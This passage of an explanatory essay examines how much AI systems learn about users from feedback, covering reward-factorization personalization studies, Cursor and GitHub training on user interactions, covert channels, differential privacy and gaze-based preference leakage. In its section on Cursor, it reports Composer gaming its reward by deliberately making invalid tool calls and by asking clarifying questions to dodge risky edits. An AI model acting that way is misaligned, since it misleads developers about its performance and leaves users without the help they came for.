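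The dimensions don't have to match anything the company asked about. Researchers have used similar analyses of likes and ratings to infer personal traits.

### Placing a newcomer with a few responses

A language model can write a practically unlimited number of answers, so the table would need a practically unlimited number of columns. Researchers instead train a few *base reward functions*, each of which gives any answer a score on one dimension, such as formality. A person's overall score for an answer is a weighted sum,

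r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Jφ_J,

where the φs are the base scores and the ws are that person's weights. The chance that the person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). This is the logistic curve from the cost example, applied to a choice between two answers instead of an accept-or-reject response. Data from the population determine the functions, and a newcomer's responses only have to determine the weights.

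*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 84 users simulated by a language model. Each user had two traits drawn from seven opposing pairs, such as a preference for long or short answers, and gave 100 preferences. For a new user, the method chose the comparisons whose outcomes it could least predict from its current estimate of the weights. It scored 77% after 5 responses, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20. The paper is inconsistent about what these scores measure. It describes them in one place as win rates over unpersonalised answers and in another as a measure of how well the method ranks pairs of answers.

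Choosing comparisons carefully and pooling data across users both reduced the number of responses needed from each person. In a separate test, 15 well-chosen comparisons worked as well as more than 40 random ones, and a model trained on one user alone needed about 25 times as much data from that user. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that, with 40 responses per person, using more than six base functions brought little improvement.

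They then recruited 28 volunteers, who each chose between two answers to each of 30 prompts. The first 15 choices set the volunteer's weights. In the other 15, the volunteers compared a personalised answer with GPT-4o's ordinary one and preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The base functions came from the simulated users, so dimensions learned from a language model's imitation of people were at least somewhat useful for real people.

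However, this test does not separate individual preferences from shared ones. If most of the volunteers simply liked shorter answers than GPT-4o gives, a single adjustment for everyone might have worked just as well. Giving some volunteers answers based on another volunteer's weights would have shown how much of the gain came from personalization.

A system can also directly estimate which earlier users a newcomer resembles. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) describes a method that first treats the newcomer as equally likely to resemble any earlier user. After each comparison, it gives more weight to the earlier users whose predicted answer matches the newcomer's, and it picks the next comparison to reveal as much as possible about whom the newcomer resembles. As with a planner's goals, a finite list limits what the system can learn. Here the list is of earlier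 users, so with 1,000 of them there are at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, to learn.

Some methods do not need the newcomer's responses. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) ranks candidate answers using a profile of the user's content, without preference labels. A cap on responses would not affect the profile.

### How much of the gain is personal

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, used a similar model but required each person's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. They tested it on three datasets. In PersonalLLM, 1,000 simulated newcomers gave 9 responses each. In a set of summaries of Reddit posts, 20 real annotators gave 50 responses each. In PRISM, which records conversations between chatbots and people in 75 countries, 643 real newcomers gave about 4 each.

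Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) repeated these tests with a newer method in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. The method describes each person by a range of plausible positions among the shared dimensions instead of a single point, so uncertain estimates count for less. The table gives the percentage of new comparisons in which each model picked the answer a newcomer preferred, where guessing would score 50%.

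| Model | PersonalLLM (simulated) | Reddit summaries (real) | PRISM (real) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues: one model for everyone | 86.4 | 64.3 | 61.0 |
| Bose and colleagues: LoRe | 93.3 | 66.7 | 71.0 |
| Lee and colleagues: one model for everyone | 90.5 | 60.4 | 60.2 |
| Lee and colleagues: LoRe | 88.6 | 61.0 | 59.7 |
| Lee and colleagues: their own method | 95.1 | 62.4 | 61.6 |

The two groups built on different language models, so only rows from the same group are comparable. The PersonalLLM column covers the most diverse set of simulated users, and the Reddit column covers models trained with 150 examples from each earlier user. LoRe's gain of 10 points on PRISM disappears in the later tests. Lee and colleagues' own method beats the single model by 4.6 points on simulated people but by only 2.0 and 1.4 points on real ones.

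Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found a reason for LoRe's high scores. The code that Bose and colleagues released stored each preferred answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a programming list, including the brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore pick the preferred answer by its punctuation. When Eldagla and colleagues corrected this, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than a general reward model with no training on these users. They report, citing private correspondence with Bose and colleagues, that the bug had affected the published figures.

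Eldagla and colleagues then fitted a model with the same structure as θᵢ = μ + δᵢ and tested what the individual components contributed by removing them. They used PRISM and Community Alignment, a larger set of comparisons from five countries. From Community Alignment they took 200 English-language users with a median of 225 comparisons each. On that dataset, the full model was about 3 percentage points more accurate than the general reward model, but removing all the individual components changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 points. On both datasets, a person's own fitted preferences predicted their choices no better than those of another person chosen at random.

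Results were similar for 60 people whom the model had not trained on. The shared component alone predicted 66.6% of their choices. Adjusting it to each person's own responses lowered this to 65.4% after 5 comparisons and 66.1% after 50, so the adjustment mostly fitted noise. The shared component transferred well between groups of users. When Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 users into two halves, the component they learned from one half predicted 67.0% of the other half's choices, compared with 67.2% for the component learned from that other half.

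A null result could mean that the method is poor at detecting individual preferences, so the researchers also tested it on data with planted preferences. In a set of 60 artificial users, a user's own fitted preferences scored 40 points higher than another user's. When the researchers added strong opposing preferences to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with 15 comparisons per person. The method can therefore detect strong individual differences with the amount of data available, but it matched only about half of the artificial users to their own preferences.

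These results make it doubtful that a handful of comparisons reveals much about a real chatbot user. In the worked example, 225 responses would have reduced a planner's remaining variance from 1 to about 0.02, which should improve predictions noticeably. Either people differ much less in these comparisons than the example assumes, or they differ in ways that the method missed. Eldagla and colleagues used a single reward model to turn answers into numbers, and they acknowledge that they could have missed weaker or differently encoded preferences. The small gains on real people in Lee and colleagues' study suggest that responses contain some information about individuals. Lee and colleagues' method was the most accurate on PRISM with anywhere from 1 to 9 responses per newcomer, and its lead over the next-best method was largest, at 1.9 points, with one response.

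There is also little independent evidence about real people. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) proposes another method for adapting to new users, and it too relies on PRISM, which has about 6 conversations per person, and on the same 40 Reddit annotators. Those annotators made about 3,750 comparisons each, but 40 people are too few to show how tastes vary across a population.

If an individual component is worth estimating, the estimate takes little computing time. Once Lee and colleagues' system has processed a new user's responses, it computes that person's weights in 0.6 milliseconds, or about 10 minutes for a million users.

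### People whom the common dimensions miss

A low-rank model describes people only along the dimensions it contains. Suppose a planner uses a wheelchair and cares most about step-free stations, while other planners hardly differ on this. The model will fit the planner's responses as closely as it can using the common dimensions, perhaps describing the planner as someone who dislikes old metro lines, and more responses will not correct this.

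Some models cannot represent every user's tastes. LoRe does not allow negative weights, so with one dimension it cannot represent two people with opposite tastes. Eldagla and colleagues tested this on their artificial users, who disagreed about many pairs of answers. With one dimension, LoRe was right 51% of the time, barely better than guessing. Their own model, which allows negative weights, was right 89% of the time.

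Minority groups can also disappear for statistical reasons. A method that keeps only the dimensions along which people vary most will tend to drop a dimension that matters to few of them. If 1% of planners differ from the rest by 3 units on some dimension, its variance across the population is only about 0.01 × 3² = 0.09, compared with 1 for a dimension on which people typically differ from the average by one unit.

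The shared component has a similar bias towards the majority. If 95% of planners have θ = 3 and the other 5% have θ = 5, the average is 3.1, and predictions based on it are off by 1.9 million for the smaller group. More responses would make the estimate of the average more precise but wouldn't reduce this error. Heavy users also pull the average towards their own θ if every response counts equally, as in Eldagla and colleagues' model.

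A large pool of users can make up for this if the developer looks for the group. One per cent of a million planners is 10,000 people. If the system could identify them, the average of one response from each would have a variance of 5/10,000 = 0.0005. To identify them, the system needs at least two responses per person, or information from elsewhere, because one response each cannot show which unusual tastes go together. Pooling can serve a minority better, but it also lets the system model that minority in detail.

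Tests on simulated users cannot reveal most of these failures, because the simulations already assume a few common dimensions. Shenfeld and colleagues gave each simulated user two traits from a short list. In PersonalLLM, each user is a mixture of ten existing reward models, so ten dimensions describe every simulated user exactly. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), which also relies on simulated users, warns that such users can be unrealistically patient or apply their preferences too mechanically, which could make personalisation look better or worse than it is.

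Another weakness is that most of Shenfeld and colleagues' win rates came from language models judging on the users' behalf. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) compared automated judges' ratings of personalised answers with human ratings. Trained reward models reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with the human ratings, and the stronger language-model judges did about as well. Trained human raters agreed only moderately with one another, so no judge could have matched their ratings perfectly, but a judge with a correlation this low could easily miss what a particular person wants.

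### Companies that train on users' responses

Makers of coding assistants already pool responses on a very large scale. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how the company Cursor trains Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next action. The editor suggests the predicted action if Tab's confidence is high enough, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key.

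Their simplified version of the training rule scores an accepted suggestion 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by suggesting code only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual rule also accounts for the suggestion's size and possible further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

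To follow this rule, a model needs to predict which suggestions people will accept. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain presume that Tab develops an internal estimate of the chance of acceptance, or at least of whether it exceeds 25%, through training, without anyone having to design it. This estimate would be a version of Kumar and Garrabrant's yes-or-no predictor limited to code edits.

Tab runs every time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, but many end without a suggestion to accept or reject. Cursor does not say how many suggestions people see. If 1% of requests produced a suggestion, Cursor would receive about 4 million responses a day. Releasing a new version of the model and collecting data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours, so about 300,000 responses would arrive in that time, carrying at most 300,000 bits.

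The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate was 28% higher. If the second figure is a relative increase and the number of requests stayed the same, programmers accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the improvement would then have come from holding back suggestions that people would have rejected. Programmers benefit from fewer interruptions, but the company stops receiving responses in the cases that the model avoids.

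Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model for longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each round of training turns billions of tokens of user interactions into scores, and that they can release a new version about every five hours. They needed large batches of data because the scores were noisy. In a test comparing versions on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

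Cursor also disclosed two ways in which Composer learned to exploit its scoring. Composer often has to call tools, for instance to read a file. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so an invalid call let Composer avoid a negative score on a task it was likely to fail. Training reinforced this, and Composer began to make invalid calls deliberately. Cursor fixed the problem by counting them as failures.

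In the other exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its score depended on the edits it made, and it lost nothing for code it did not write. The rate of editing would have dropped sharply, but the company noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the scoring.

In both cases the model learned about the company's scoring procedure instead of what users wanted. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such exploits easier to catch, because people trying to get work done will notice when a model does not help them. This is plausible for broken tool calls and missing edits, but less reassuring about faults that users do not notice, such as code that works today but is hard to maintain. A model that got better at hiding those faults would also score well.

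Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or kinds of work. These versions would add a component between the shared one and the individual one. For a small organisation, that component might describe only a few dozen people.

GitHub announced a similar use of data for its coding assistant, Copilot, in *Updates to GitHub Copilot interaction data usage policy*. Since 24 April 2026, it has been able to train on interactions from users of the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opt out. The policy excludes the Business and Enterprise plans. The data can include suggestions that users accepted or modified and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but also prompts, the code around the cursor, comments, file names and how users navigate.

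Before this change, GitHub had trained on data from Microsoft's employees. It reports higher acceptance rates in several programming languages but gives no figures. It expects data from a wider range of users to help with more kinds of tasks. If training on one company's staff improves suggestions for other people, the model must have learned something programmers share, though this could be about code as much as about their goals.

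GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* says that the company may share the data with affiliates, including Microsoft, but not with outside AI providers for their own training. It also promises to remove identifying details or aggregate the data where possible, and to stop collecting a user's data once they opt out. These measures mostly protect the individual component. The shared component can be estimated without names, and in the worked example one person leaving would raise its variance by only one part in a million. Formal privacy guarantees for pooled data similarly distinguish what a model reveals about one person from what it reveals about everyone.

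Neither company has published a measurement of how much its models learned about people. An accept rate can rise because a model writes better code, because it has learned what programmers in general will accept, or because it adapts to the individual programmer using it. Eldagla and colleagues' comparison suggests a way to separate the last two. A company could predict each programmer's responses from that person's own history, from another programmer's and from the whole population's, then compare the accuracy of the predictions.

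## Whether a limit on each interaction bounds the total

Developers who want a system to learn little about its users could cap the information that each interaction passes on, for example by forwarding only some of the planner's verdicts or reversing some of them at random. Even a small cap limits only how fast information arrives, so the total can still grow large over many interactions.

### The limit times the number of interactions

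Let b be the per-interaction limit in bits. Cumulative information is the sum of what each response adds to the earlier ones, so n interactions pass at most nb bits. Since the limit does not restrict n, nb can grow indefinitely, and the limit alone gives no finite bound on the total.

How well a limit protects people depends on how often they respond. With a limit of b = 0.001 bits per response, a planner who reviews three plans a week reveals at most 0.16 bits a year, and would need nearly 130 years to reveal 20 bits. Under the same limit, a coding assistant that collects 4 million responses a day could receive up to 4,000 bits daily.

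This refutes the claim that a per-interaction limit bounds the total, but it does not prove that any rate above zero eventually yields a detailed model. The product nb is an upper limit, and the actual total can be far lower. For example, if ten fixed numbers describe the planner's goals, the information grows only logarithmically in the long run.

Even without a limit on each interaction, the total is finite when goals come from a finite list. For the earlier list of a million sets of goals, the total is at most 20 bits. But a system that has gained all 20 bits has identified the planner's goals exactly, so this bound does not prevent the system from learning everything about them.

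The limit also has to apply to what each response adds to the earlier ones. Suppose a privacy tool tries to hide whether a planner prefers rail or buses. In the first interaction it sends the result of a coin flip. In the second it sends the planner's preference, but reverses it if the coin landed tails. Each message on its own looks like a fair coin flip and carries no information about the preference, but the two together reveal it completely. A developer who measured each message separately would count a total of zero bits, although the system had received one.

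The total leak cannot exceed the sum of the individual leaks when responses are independent given the planner's goals, because earlier responses then only make later ones more predictable. It can when responses share an error, as the two messages share the coin. *Formal Approaches to Information Hiding* (Alvim, 2011) showed that a simple noisy channel is the wrong model for systems in which secrets and outputs take turns and influence each other. It instead used a channel with memory and feedback, and measured leakage by *directed information*, which counts only what flows from the secret to the output at each step. The difference matters when a system persuades planners to like rail, because its outputs become correlated with their goals and mutual information rises even if the planners have told it nothing.

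### What computer security learned about slow leaks

Computer security researchers faced a similar problem decades ago with *covert channels*, which pass information in ways a system's designers did not intend. For instance, a program with access to secret files might signal to an outside program by varying how long it takes to reply.

The US Department of Defense's 1985 criteria for secure computers rated covert channels by speed. More than 100 bits per second was considered high, because many terminals ran at about that speed, and less than 1 bit per second was considered acceptable in most settings. The criteria also called for a way to audit channels that might exceed one bit every ten seconds. The department tolerated slow leaks because closing them often slowed the computer for legitimate users. But a channel just under 1 bit per second can pass about 86,000 bits in a day, enough for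 some 1,800 words of plain text.

Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, objected that even a channel's capacity, its highest reliable long-run rate, is not enough to judge the danger. They described a channel whose first bit takes one tick of a clock, its second two ticks, its third four, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate is

n / (2ⁿ − 1),

which falls towards zero as n grows. The capacity is therefore zero, but the channel still delivers a 4-bit message without error in 15 ticks. Another of their channels delivers 100 bits in the first tick and pure noise from then on. Its capacity is also zero.

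The slowing channel's total grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the time, while the other channel's total stops at 100 bits. A long-run rate of zero therefore does not determine whether the total is bounded. A planner whose goals are ten fixed numbers resembles the slowing channel.

Moskowitz and Kang proposed that designers also set a "small message criterion", which states how long a message may leak, how accurately, and in how much time. A developer might require that the system be unable to identify which of four priorities the planner has (a 2-bit message) with more than 50% accuracy within a year. This requirement specifies something the developer wants to protect, which a rate alone does not.

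*A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* distinguishes systems that a small, fixed amount of leaked information can compromise from systems that are compromised only by a sufficiently high continuous rate of leakage. Human goals include both kinds of secret. A person's religion or main political loyalty takes only a few bits to state, so a rate limit only delays its discovery. A day-by-day record of how someone's wishes change needs a steady supply of bits, so a rate limit keeps that record sparse.

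Reducing the capacity of a hidden channel can make a system less useful. In one of Moskowitz and Kang's examples, 15 users share a database, and an update by the user with the lowest clearance succeeds only if everyone agrees. Another user can secretly send that user a bit by agreeing or refusing. The system can obscure this signal by adding random refusals. If each user refuses 10% of the time, the capacity falls from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.15, but an ordinary update then takes nearly five attempts on average. At 30%, the capacity is about 0.005 bits and an update takes around 210 attempts. Similarly, a developer who randomly reverses planners' verdicts to hide the planners' goals also obscures which plans were bad.

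### Budgets, shrinking limits and frozen systems

Developers can bound the total directly by setting a lifetime limit of, say, 10 bits on what the system can learn about each planner. Once the system reaches the limit, it receives no more of that planner's responses. *Privacy-guaranteed Two-Agent Interactions Using Information-Theoretic Mechanisms* (Moraffah and Sankar, 2016) studies a limit of this kind for two parties who repeatedly exchange data. In the paper's example, operators of neighbouring parts of a power grid need each other's measurements but want to hide part of their internal state.

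The parties can provably divide a total leakage budget over any number of rounds without loss. The leaks from the individual rounds, each measured given everything in the earlier rounds, add up exactly to the total. Spreading the exchange over several rounds can even leak less than a single exchange with the same accuracy, but not for data with a bell-shaped distribution.

A budget of bits is hard to track because calculating how many bits a response carries requires knowing how likely different goals are and how people with those goals respond. Moraffah and Sankar assume that the parties have enough data to estimate these probabilities. A developer who wants a system without a model of people would therefore need a rough model of people to enforce the budget, though it could stay outside the system. The alternative is to count every yes or no as 1 bit, the maximum it can carry. A 10-bit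 budget would then run out after ten responses, even if each carried only 0.01 bits and a thousand would have fit within it.

A budget for each person also fails to protect what planners' goals have in common, since a system can learn this from one response from each planner. Protecting it requires a single budget for all planners, which would run out very quickly.

Another approach is to tighten the limit with every interaction. If the ith interaction may pass at most b/i² bits, the total is at most

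b (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = (π²/6) b ≈ 1.645b.

The total never exceeds 1.65b, however long the planner uses the system. The total stays bounded only if the limit shrinks fast enough. If the ith interaction may pass b/i bits, the limit still falls to zero, but the sum reaches about 14.4b after a million interactions and continues to rise.

The drawback of the b/i² rule is that the system learns almost everything at the beginning. The first ten interactions account for 94% of the total. If b is 1 bit, the hundredth interaction can pass at most 0.0001 bits. A planner who was in a bad mood during the first few reviews would have almost no chance to correct the impression this gave.

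Shrinking limits also make it impossible to follow a goal that drifts. In the earlier random-walk example, θ typically moves by about 1 million over 10,000 responses. A system under the b/i² rule would have used nearly all its bits to locate θ's starting point and would have almost no information about the drift. Any limit on the lifetime total eventually has this effect, because the drift keeps adding uncertainty while the system can receive only a finite amount of information. Developers therefore cannot build a system that both keeps up with a drifting goal and holds a bounded amount of information about the goal's history.

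Developers can also fix the number of updates and then freeze the system. A team that chooses among eight versions ten times passes on at most 30 bits, provided it draws up the versions without looking at the responses. After the freeze, people can keep accepting and rejecting outputs without passing any more information to the system. An auditor can easily check this bound by counting the updates and confirming that the system stores no memory of past sessions.

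But the team can then no longer repair faults that people discover later. That would be a large change for a company such as Cursor, which would use up ten updates of Composer in about two days at its current pace. The bound also covers only one system. If the company trains a successor on people's responses to the frozen system, the successor starts with all the information that the freeze kept out of the original.

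### Fresh noise and reused noise

Noise can protect individual answers, and *differential privacy* is a common way to measure how well. It guarantees that changing one person's data alters the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger protection.

Suppose a system wants to know whether a planner prefers rail to buses. The planner's software sends the true answer with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and the opposite answer otherwise. At ε = 0.1 it sends the truth 52.5% of the time. If both preferences are equally likely beforehand, an answer carries

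1 − H(0.525) ≈ 0.0018 bits.

The protection weakens if the system repeats the question and the software draws fresh noise each time. After 1,600 answers, about 840 will match the truth, or 52.5%. The standard error of that share is 1.25 percentage points, so it is two standard errors above an even split. If the system accepts the majority answer, it will be right about 98% of the time, and it will have gained about 0.9 of the 1 bit available.

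Privacy researchers study this loss under the name of *composition*. One answer can multiply the odds between the two possible preferences by at most e^0.1. Two answers with independent noise can multiply them by at most e^0.2, and k answers by at most e^(0.1k), so the epsilons add up, just as the bits in nb do. After 1,600 answers the guarantee is ε = 160, which is worthless because it allows odds with 70 digits. The odds get that high only if every answer favors the same preference. Usually most answers cancel out, and a surplus of 80 matching answers gives odds of e^8, or about 3,000 to 1, which is far below the limit but still enough to expose the planner.

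Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova (2014), in *RAPPOR*, illustrate the problem with a survey technique from the 1960s. Someone who faces a sensitive question secretly flips a coin. On tails they answer truthfully, and on heads they flip again and let the coin choose the answer. Each answer is true 75% of the time, which gives ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. If someone answers the same question 100 times and says yes 75 times, the 50 more yeses than noes make yes 3⁵⁰ times as likely as no to be the true answer, so the chance that the true answer is no is about 1.4 × 10⁻²⁴.

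Their solution is to draw the noise once. The planner's software randomises its first answer, stores it, and gives the same answer whenever the question comes up again. In the example with ε = 0.1, the total stays at 0.0018 bits after 1,600 repetitions or 1,600 million. The stored error is shared across responses, like the errors that limit what correlated responses can reveal, but here the software creates it on purpose.

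Always sending an identical answer creates another risk, because a RAPPOR report contains many bits, and an unchanging string of noisy bits could serve as a serial number for tracking the person. Erlingsson and colleagues therefore add a second layer of noise, drawn afresh for each report. Someone who collects enough reports can average away this second layer and recover the stored answer, but never the true answer behind it. With one of their settings, the stored version of each bit is correct 75% of the time. If the true bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1, even an endless series of reports then reveals at most 0.19 bits of information about it. Google used the method in its Chrome browser for users who had agreed to send statistics.

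The method still lets companies learn about populations, as intended. If a million planners each send one answer with ε = 0.1, the company can estimate the share who prefer rail to within about one percentage point. Repeating the question with the same noise doesn't improve this estimate, but one answer per person is already enough. Reusing noise therefore protects the individual component of people's goals but not the shared component.

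It also depends on the system asking exactly the same question each time, which an AI system that shows plans rarely does. Suppose the software stores a noisy verdict for each plan and the system moves one bus stop between showings. Each version then counts as a new question with new noise, so 1,600 slightly different rail plans give the system 1,600 separate draws of the noise. To prevent this, the software would have to add the noise to the preference for rail itself and work out every verdict from that noisy preference. It would then need a description of the planner's goals and a way to recognise every question that bears on them.

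### When the protected answer changes

Reusing noise gives full protection only if the true answer stays the same or changes in a way unrelated to earlier answers. Erlingsson and colleagues give the example of people reporting their age in days. The true answer is new every day, so the software draws new noise every day, but each answer determines all the others. Someone who combines the reports can eventually work out the person's age. Erlingsson and colleagues suggest stopping the collection after a certain number of reports or increasing the noise exponentially, which amount to a lifetime budget and a shrinking limit, respectively.

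A planner's goals, like age, change gradually. If θ moves by 10,000 between responses, today's value is nearly the same as yesterday's. If each new value got fresh noise, a system could average out much of the noise over neighbouring days. Reusing yesterday's noisy value would protect the planner, but the system's answer would become increasingly outdated.

Joseph, Ullman and colleagues (2018), in *Local Differential Privacy for Evolving Data*, criticised large deployments for repeatedly collecting data with methods designed for a single use, which they argued gives no meaningful privacy guarantee over long periods. They developed a method for the *local model*, in which each person's device adds noise to data before sending it. The method keeps population statistics up to date, and its privacy guarantee weakens with the number of changes in the underlying distribution rather than the number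 of data collections.

With this method, if planners' preferences as a group shifted four times in ten years, the loss of privacy would depend on those four shifts rather than on the 520 rounds of weekly collection. The benefit is smaller for a population whose goals change all the time, and over an unlimited period the privacy loss from even rare changes can grow without limit. The method is also meant for group statistics, such as how common an answer is. If a company wanted to follow each planner's own θ, each planner's changes would add separately to the privacy loss.

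### Hiding one attribute completely

A limit of exactly zero bounds the total, because zero times any number of interactions is zero. In *Privacy Tradeoffs in Predictive Analytics*, Ioannidis, Montanari and colleagues (2014) achieved a limit of zero for a single attribute, such as gender or political affiliation, in a service that predicts people's ratings of films and television programmes.

They assume that a person's rating of item j follows a low-rank model with one extra term:

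rⱼ = (the match between the person's tastes and the item) + x₀vⱼ + noise.

x₀ is the private attribute, which is +1 for one group and −1 for the other, and vⱼ is half the gap between the two groups' average ratings of item j. The company estimates these gaps from people who have disclosed the attribute and publishes the estimates. A user's software then subtracts x₀vⱼ from each rating before sending it.

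Suppose planners rate transit plans from 1 to 5, and those who own cars rate a park-and-ride scheme one point higher on average than those who do not. This one-point gap means vⱼ is 0.5. A car owner who would give the scheme 4.5 reports 4, and a planner without a car who would give it 3.5 also reports 4. Ioannidis and colleagues call this the *midpoint protocol* because both ratings move to the midpoint between the groups. The reported rating then depends only on the planner's other tastes and the noise.

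Under these assumptions the reports contain no information about the attribute, either individually or together. The company learns nothing about x₀ however many times the user returns, even if it chooses later items based on earlier reports. Ioannidis and colleagues also proved that no other protocol that hides the attribute completely can estimate the user's remaining tastes more accurately in the worst case. The company cannot reach this accuracy if it publishes less than the gaps.

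They tested the protocol and a variant of it on three sets of ratings, the largest with 26,000 users. Earlier studies had inferred attributes such as gender or age from unprotected ratings with 65–86% accuracy. With the protocol, several standard classifiers ranked a random member of one group above a random member of the other less than 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Predictions of ratings became only 2–5% less accurate.

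The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The company must publish correct gaps, and the user's software must follow the protocol. The attribute must shift each rating by a fixed amount that does not depend on the person's other tastes, and those tastes must be unrelated to the attribute. If car owners generally like suburban plans, a system that learns a planner's taste for suburban plans has learned something about whether that planner owns a car. The classifiers' small advantage over chance may come partly from such departures from the model, and a small leak in every rating could add up over long use.

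The choice of what to rate can also reveal the attribute. If 40% of planners who own cars rate the park-and-ride scheme but only 10% of other planners do, any rating of the scheme suggests that the planner owns a car. In the variant for this case, a car owner's software withholds three-quarters of these ratings at random, so both groups send one 10% of the time, but the company loses the withheld ratings.

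Accept-or-reject responses are harder to adjust because they aren't numbers that software can subtract from. If car owners accept a plan 60% of the time and other people accept it 40% of the time, the car owners' software could turn a third of their acceptances into rejections, so that both groups accept it 40% of the time. But the software would have to make the groups' responses match across whole sequences of plans as well as on each plan, and every changed response would make the system worse at judging plans.

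The midpoint protocol also does not limit what the company learns about the rest of a person's goals, because it is designed to let the company estimate them as accurately as possible. It suits someone who wants to keep one fact secret from a service that otherwise models them in detail. In Kumar and Garrabrant's audit problem, developers would have to hide whatever determines approval, and a system that received no information about it could not learn from approval.

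### Signals beyond the yes or no

A limit on each interaction is only as reliable as the developer's account of the information people send during it. An accept-or-reject response carries at most 1 bit, but people send much more information than the response contains.

How long a planner takes to give a verdict is also informative. Moskowitz and Kang distinguish storage channels, which carry different replies, from timing channels, which carry the same reply after different delays. A planner's verdict is both. If a system can tell quick verdicts from slow ones, it receives one of four signals, which carries up to 2 bits. In the cost example, a slow acceptance might mean the plan's cost is close to the most the planner would pay, whereas a quick one suggests the planner would have paid much more.

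Edits carry even more information. If a planner accepts a plan but moves one bus stop to one of 1,000 equally plausible places, the edit alone conveys up to 10 bits. A 20-word prompt would carry 20 bits even if each word conveyed only one, though much of this may be about the city rather than the planner. GitHub's policy for training Copilot covers both edits and prompts.

People also reveal their preferences without meaning to. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) recorded how people read chatbot answers. The study recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 59 workers and 1,336 tasks after quality checks. Workers chose unfamiliar topics, asked at least three questions about each and rated the answers. In about half of the tasks, they compared answers from two models side by side.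 About ten times a second, software recorded the mouse's position and estimated from the webcam where on the screen the worker was looking.

The researchers then tried to predict which of two answers each worker preferred, using 695 comparisons. The table gives the accuracy of each method. The last column converts accuracy to bits, assuming that either answer is equally likely to be preferred and that errors are equally common in both directions.

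| Information used | Accuracy | Bits about the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the question and answers | 55% | 0.009 |
| Gaze without mouse | 61% | 0.034 |
| Mouse without gaze | 63% | 0.047 |
| Mouse and gaze | 64% | 0.059 |

Mouse movements were more useful than eye movements, especially for long answers, because people have to move the pointer into the text to scroll. Workers also tended to spend more time on the answer they preferred and to read further into it. Chang and colleagues could not predict preferences well from the text alone, which suggests that the answers were of similar quality and that the choice was partly a matter of taste.

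The 64% figure is probably somewhat too high. Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful measurements using all the comparisons, including those they later used to test the predictions. Without this selection, mouse and gaze together reached 61%, or about 0.034 bits. The workers also knew they were being recorded and were paid, so they may have read more attentively than ordinary users do.

Even 0.034 bits is about 19 times the 0.0018 bits that a noisy answer with ε = 0.1 carries. If a developer added that noise to the planner's verdicts but let the system observe the mouse movements, most of the information would reach the system through the movements. The planner also makes new movements for each output, so reusing the noise in the verdict would not stop information from the movements from accumulating.

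Such signals may matter most when people give no verdict. Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If 2% of answers received a rating, and each rating provided one bit, ratings would average 0.02 bits per answer. That is less than half the table's figure for the mouse without gaze. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the table's figure comes from side-by-side comparisons. Still, they suggest that a company could learn more from how people read answers than from how they rate them.

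The information can also reach a model through training. Chang and colleagues trained eight small language models on the preferences that their methods predicted, and an AI judge scored the models' answers from 1 to 10. Training on predictions from the text raised the average score by 0.12 points, and training on predictions that used mouse movements raised it by 0.35. Training on the workers' stated choices raised it by 0.11, but this used a different training method, so the figures do not show that mouse movements are better than stated choices. Chang and colleagues warn that their work could encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without consent.

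Developers can close some of these paths by putting a narrow gateway between people and the system. Moskowitz and Kang describe a device called the pump, which buffers messages and acknowledges them after partly random delays, so the timing of the acknowledgements reveals little. A gateway for planners could collect their verdicts during the day, discard everything except the yes or no, and deliver the results at midnight in a fixed order. By the data-processing inequality, the system could then learn no more from the planners than those verdicts contain.

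A gateway like this is practical for a system that designs transit networks from maps and budgets. It is much less practical for a general assistant, whose users have to say what they want before it can do anything. A single request can carry more information about a person's goals than thousands of verdicts limited to 0.001 bits each.

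## How much information a detailed model of a person needs

Multiplying the bits per response by the number of responses gives the most a system could know about a planner. Whether that is enough for a detailed model depends on what the model has to do. It might have to distinguish the planner from everyone else, predict whether they will accept the next plan, infer something they never disclosed, or predict what they would choose in a situation unlike any they have faced. These tasks need very different amounts of information, and a system can succeed at one while failing at the others.

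### Four meanings of "detailed"

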